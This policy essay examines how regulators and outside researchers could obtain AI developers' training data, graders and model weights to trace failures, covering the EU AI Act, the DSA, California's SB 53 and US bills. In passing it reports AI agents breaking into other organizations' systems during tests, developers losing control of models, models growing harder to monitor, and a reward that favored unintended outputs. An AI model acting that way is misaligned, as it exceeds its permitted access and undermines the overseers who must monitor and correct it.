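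The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting California in the xAI case, argues in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* that the companies building AI systems shouldn't also decide what the public gets to know about those systems. The statement concerns public disclosure, but the argument applies equally to investigations of failures. A developer could do the calculations while outside researchers chose which failure to investigate, specified the test in advance and saw all the results. Most of the personal data, trade secrets and copyrighted text would then stay inside the company. But few developers are likely to agree to this unless someone can require it.

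## Who can demand more than a summary

In the EU, the European Commission can require AI developers to hand over unpublished information, and it can inspect their models. Outside researchers have no such right. They can send the Commission evidence, and it may investigate or even hire them. In the United States, regulators have weaker powers, and researchers can't demand information from developers either.

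### The confidential documentation

*Annex XI* of the AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that describes the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, filtered and selected the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. The documentation must also state the aim of the training and the reasons for the developer's main design choices.

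The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to also describe any alignment and fine-tuning. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

Someone tracing a failure would learn more from this documentation than from a public summary. For example, OpenAI might have documented the reward for the Nerdy personality, because that reward was part of what the model was optimizing for. OpenAI wouldn't have mentioned goblins, since it didn't yet know that the reward favored them. Nobody could calculate an influence score from such descriptions, either.

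Outside researchers can't read developers' technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers provide it to the AI Office on request, and even national authorities have to request it through the AI Office.

### Requesting information and inspecting models

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request this documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a developer is complying with the law. That could include the training data, or the graders and logs from reinforcement learning. But the Commission has to state its purpose, and many failures, almost certainly including the goblins, break no rule in the Act. The Commission would have a better case after a serious failure in a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks. Knowing why the model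 misbehaved would help to show whether the developer had done so.

Article 92 covers access to the model. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to all the access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. This addresses a weakness of most supervised access, where the developer can learn what the researchers suspect.

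The regulation never mentions training data. An evaluator could argue that some employees can open the data, so employee-level access should include it. The developer could reply that Article 92 covers access to the model, which doesn't include the data. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so the question is still open.

The Commission may be able to avoid the argument by using both powers, requesting the fine-tuning data as information under Article 91 and the weights under Article 92. Its evaluators could then calculate influence scores, which require both. No outsider is known to have had both for a closed commercial model.

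### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests, dated August 24, 2026, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the companies included some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them.

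The questions about data concerned copyright. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the office had contacted developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. These requests may lead to more summaries, but a developer can answer them fully without explaining how any of its data affected a model's behavior.

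The Commission also asked some companies about safety. It wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor the use of released models, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how much access they give outside evaluators. The answers about evaluator access could help researchers by showing regulators what developers already allow, but Euractiv doesn't report any question about access to training data.

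Little is publicly known about companies' replies to these requests. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. Incorrect or misleading answers can also lead to fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, none of the reported questions was about how the behavior had arisen in training.

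By early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Some legal experts doubt that it can, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If they are right, the Commission may not be able to demand data about failures that occur before a model is released.

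Even when developers reply, the Commission has to judge whether their answers are accurate. In an open letter that Uuk also summarizes, several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding rules rely on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. For training data, the EU would have to require hashes, checkpoints and logs, which Annex XI doesn't do.

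### Ways in for an outside researcher

A researcher who thinks particular data caused a failure can alert the Commission in several ways, but most of them would not let her see the developer's data.

| Route | What it requires | Who sees the developer's information |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the AI Office | Evidence she already has | The AI Office, if it investigates |
| Alert from the scientific panel | A majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members | The AI Office, if it investigates |
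| Information request from the panel | The support of 20 members and the AI Office's approval | The panel members assigned to the task |
| Evaluation of the model | A decision by the AI Office | The AI Office and any experts it appoints |

The AI Office has a complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes. An employee who knows that a grader rewarded dangerous answers could report it through the whistleblower tool, which might give the Commission grounds for a request under Article 91.

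The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send the office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and the panel can base it partly on information it has gathered itself. A researcher with only API access could therefore contribute by showing that a chatbot often recommends the dangerous remedy. In October 2026, the European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

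The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. If three members ask, the chair can arrange a public hearing, where outside researchers could present evidence. If the panel wants information from a developer, the member leading the task must explain why it is necessary. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and can refuse it. If it agrees, only the members working on the task, normally a leader and up to two others, can see the answer. They must keep it confidential, so they couldn't show it to the researcher whose evidence prompted the request.

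An outside researcher would get the most access by becoming one of the experts who evaluate a model. The Commission chooses them through an open call or directly from the panel. It checks whether they can keep information secure and considers any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Considering contracts protects the experts' independence, but it may count against some of the most experienced people, since developers often hire outside evaluators to test their models. The experts must also keep developers' secrets, so one who traced a failure to a reward signal might be able to tell the Commission but not other researchers.

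### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU already gives researchers a right to data in another field. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to public data. For data that aren't public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and then requires the platform to provide the data.

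*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists the conditions researchers must meet to be vetted under the DSA. They must belong to a research organization, which can be a civil society group that does scientific research. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. Their research must concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The DSA also requires them to make their results publicly available free of charge, whereas experts under the AI Act work mainly for the Commission.

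The first results were poor. Burnat and Davidson compared the late-2024 policies of 19 large services with Article 40 and found few formal programs for vetted researchers. X, formerly Twitter, had closed its academic program in 2023 and was charging up to $5,000 a month for data. It announced a new research service in January 2024 but had given no details by the end of the year. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow public posts. TikTok was very selective about whom it admitted.

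Part of the reason is that the EU's detailed rules for non-public data took effect only in October 2025, so the audit can't show how well the full procedure works. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came more than two years after the rules began to apply to X, longer than many AI models stay in use.

Article 40 doesn't cover training data. A researcher could use it to study posts on X, some of which probably went into training Grok, but she couldn't find out which ones xAI had used.

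It has two advantages as a model for access to training data. A regulator decides who qualifies, so a developer can't choose only friendly researchers, and the researchers can publish. Burnat and Davidson also argue that secure enclaves and added noise could protect privacy on the platforms, and that the remaining barriers are institutional rather than technical. Remote execution could also protect privacy for many questions about training data.

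A similar law for training data would need changes. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if giving access would seriously endanger trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the data. Developers could raise that objection to almost every request, as xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 suggests. The law would have to make supervised access the normal response to the objection, rather than let developers refuse access.

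A right to data would also have to cover the graders, the reinforcement learning logs and, for influence scores, the model weights. Platforms mostly search records they already have to answer data requests, while a removal test requires the developer to train a new model. The right would therefore be of limited use for removal tests unless the law also specified who pays for the computing.

### California's SB 53

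California's main law on the safety of advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarizes their risk assessments and explains how much outside evaluators were involved.

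SB 53 doesn't require companies to involve outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that nobody from outside had tested its model. The law also doesn't give regulators or researchers a right to inspect training data, which AB 2013 covers only through public summaries.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The report must include the date, a short description, and the reason the incident qualifies, but the developer doesn't have to look for a cause in the training data. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so researchers can't request them. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, and such an employee may be the only person outside management who knows what a model was trained on.

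### Proposals in Congress

Several bills in the US Congress would give the federal government more power over AI developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. One would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it in September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

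*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three other bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

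These main provisions concern evaluations, approval and liability. None of them would give independent researchers a right to see training data.

Evaluators who work inside a company could still make a big difference. METR learned much more at OpenAI each time it returned, and a government evaluator who was there all year could ask for missing records as soon as a failure was discovered. The final text of the law would determine whether she could open the training data. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so she would arrive too late for any model released before then, unless the developer had kept that model's records.

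The SAFE AI Act might help outsiders more through its liability rules, which would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Someone harmed by a model could then sue and ask a court to let her experts inspect the training data, as the news publishers did with OpenAI. But the experts would have to wait until the model had harmed someone, and the court might not let them publish what they found.
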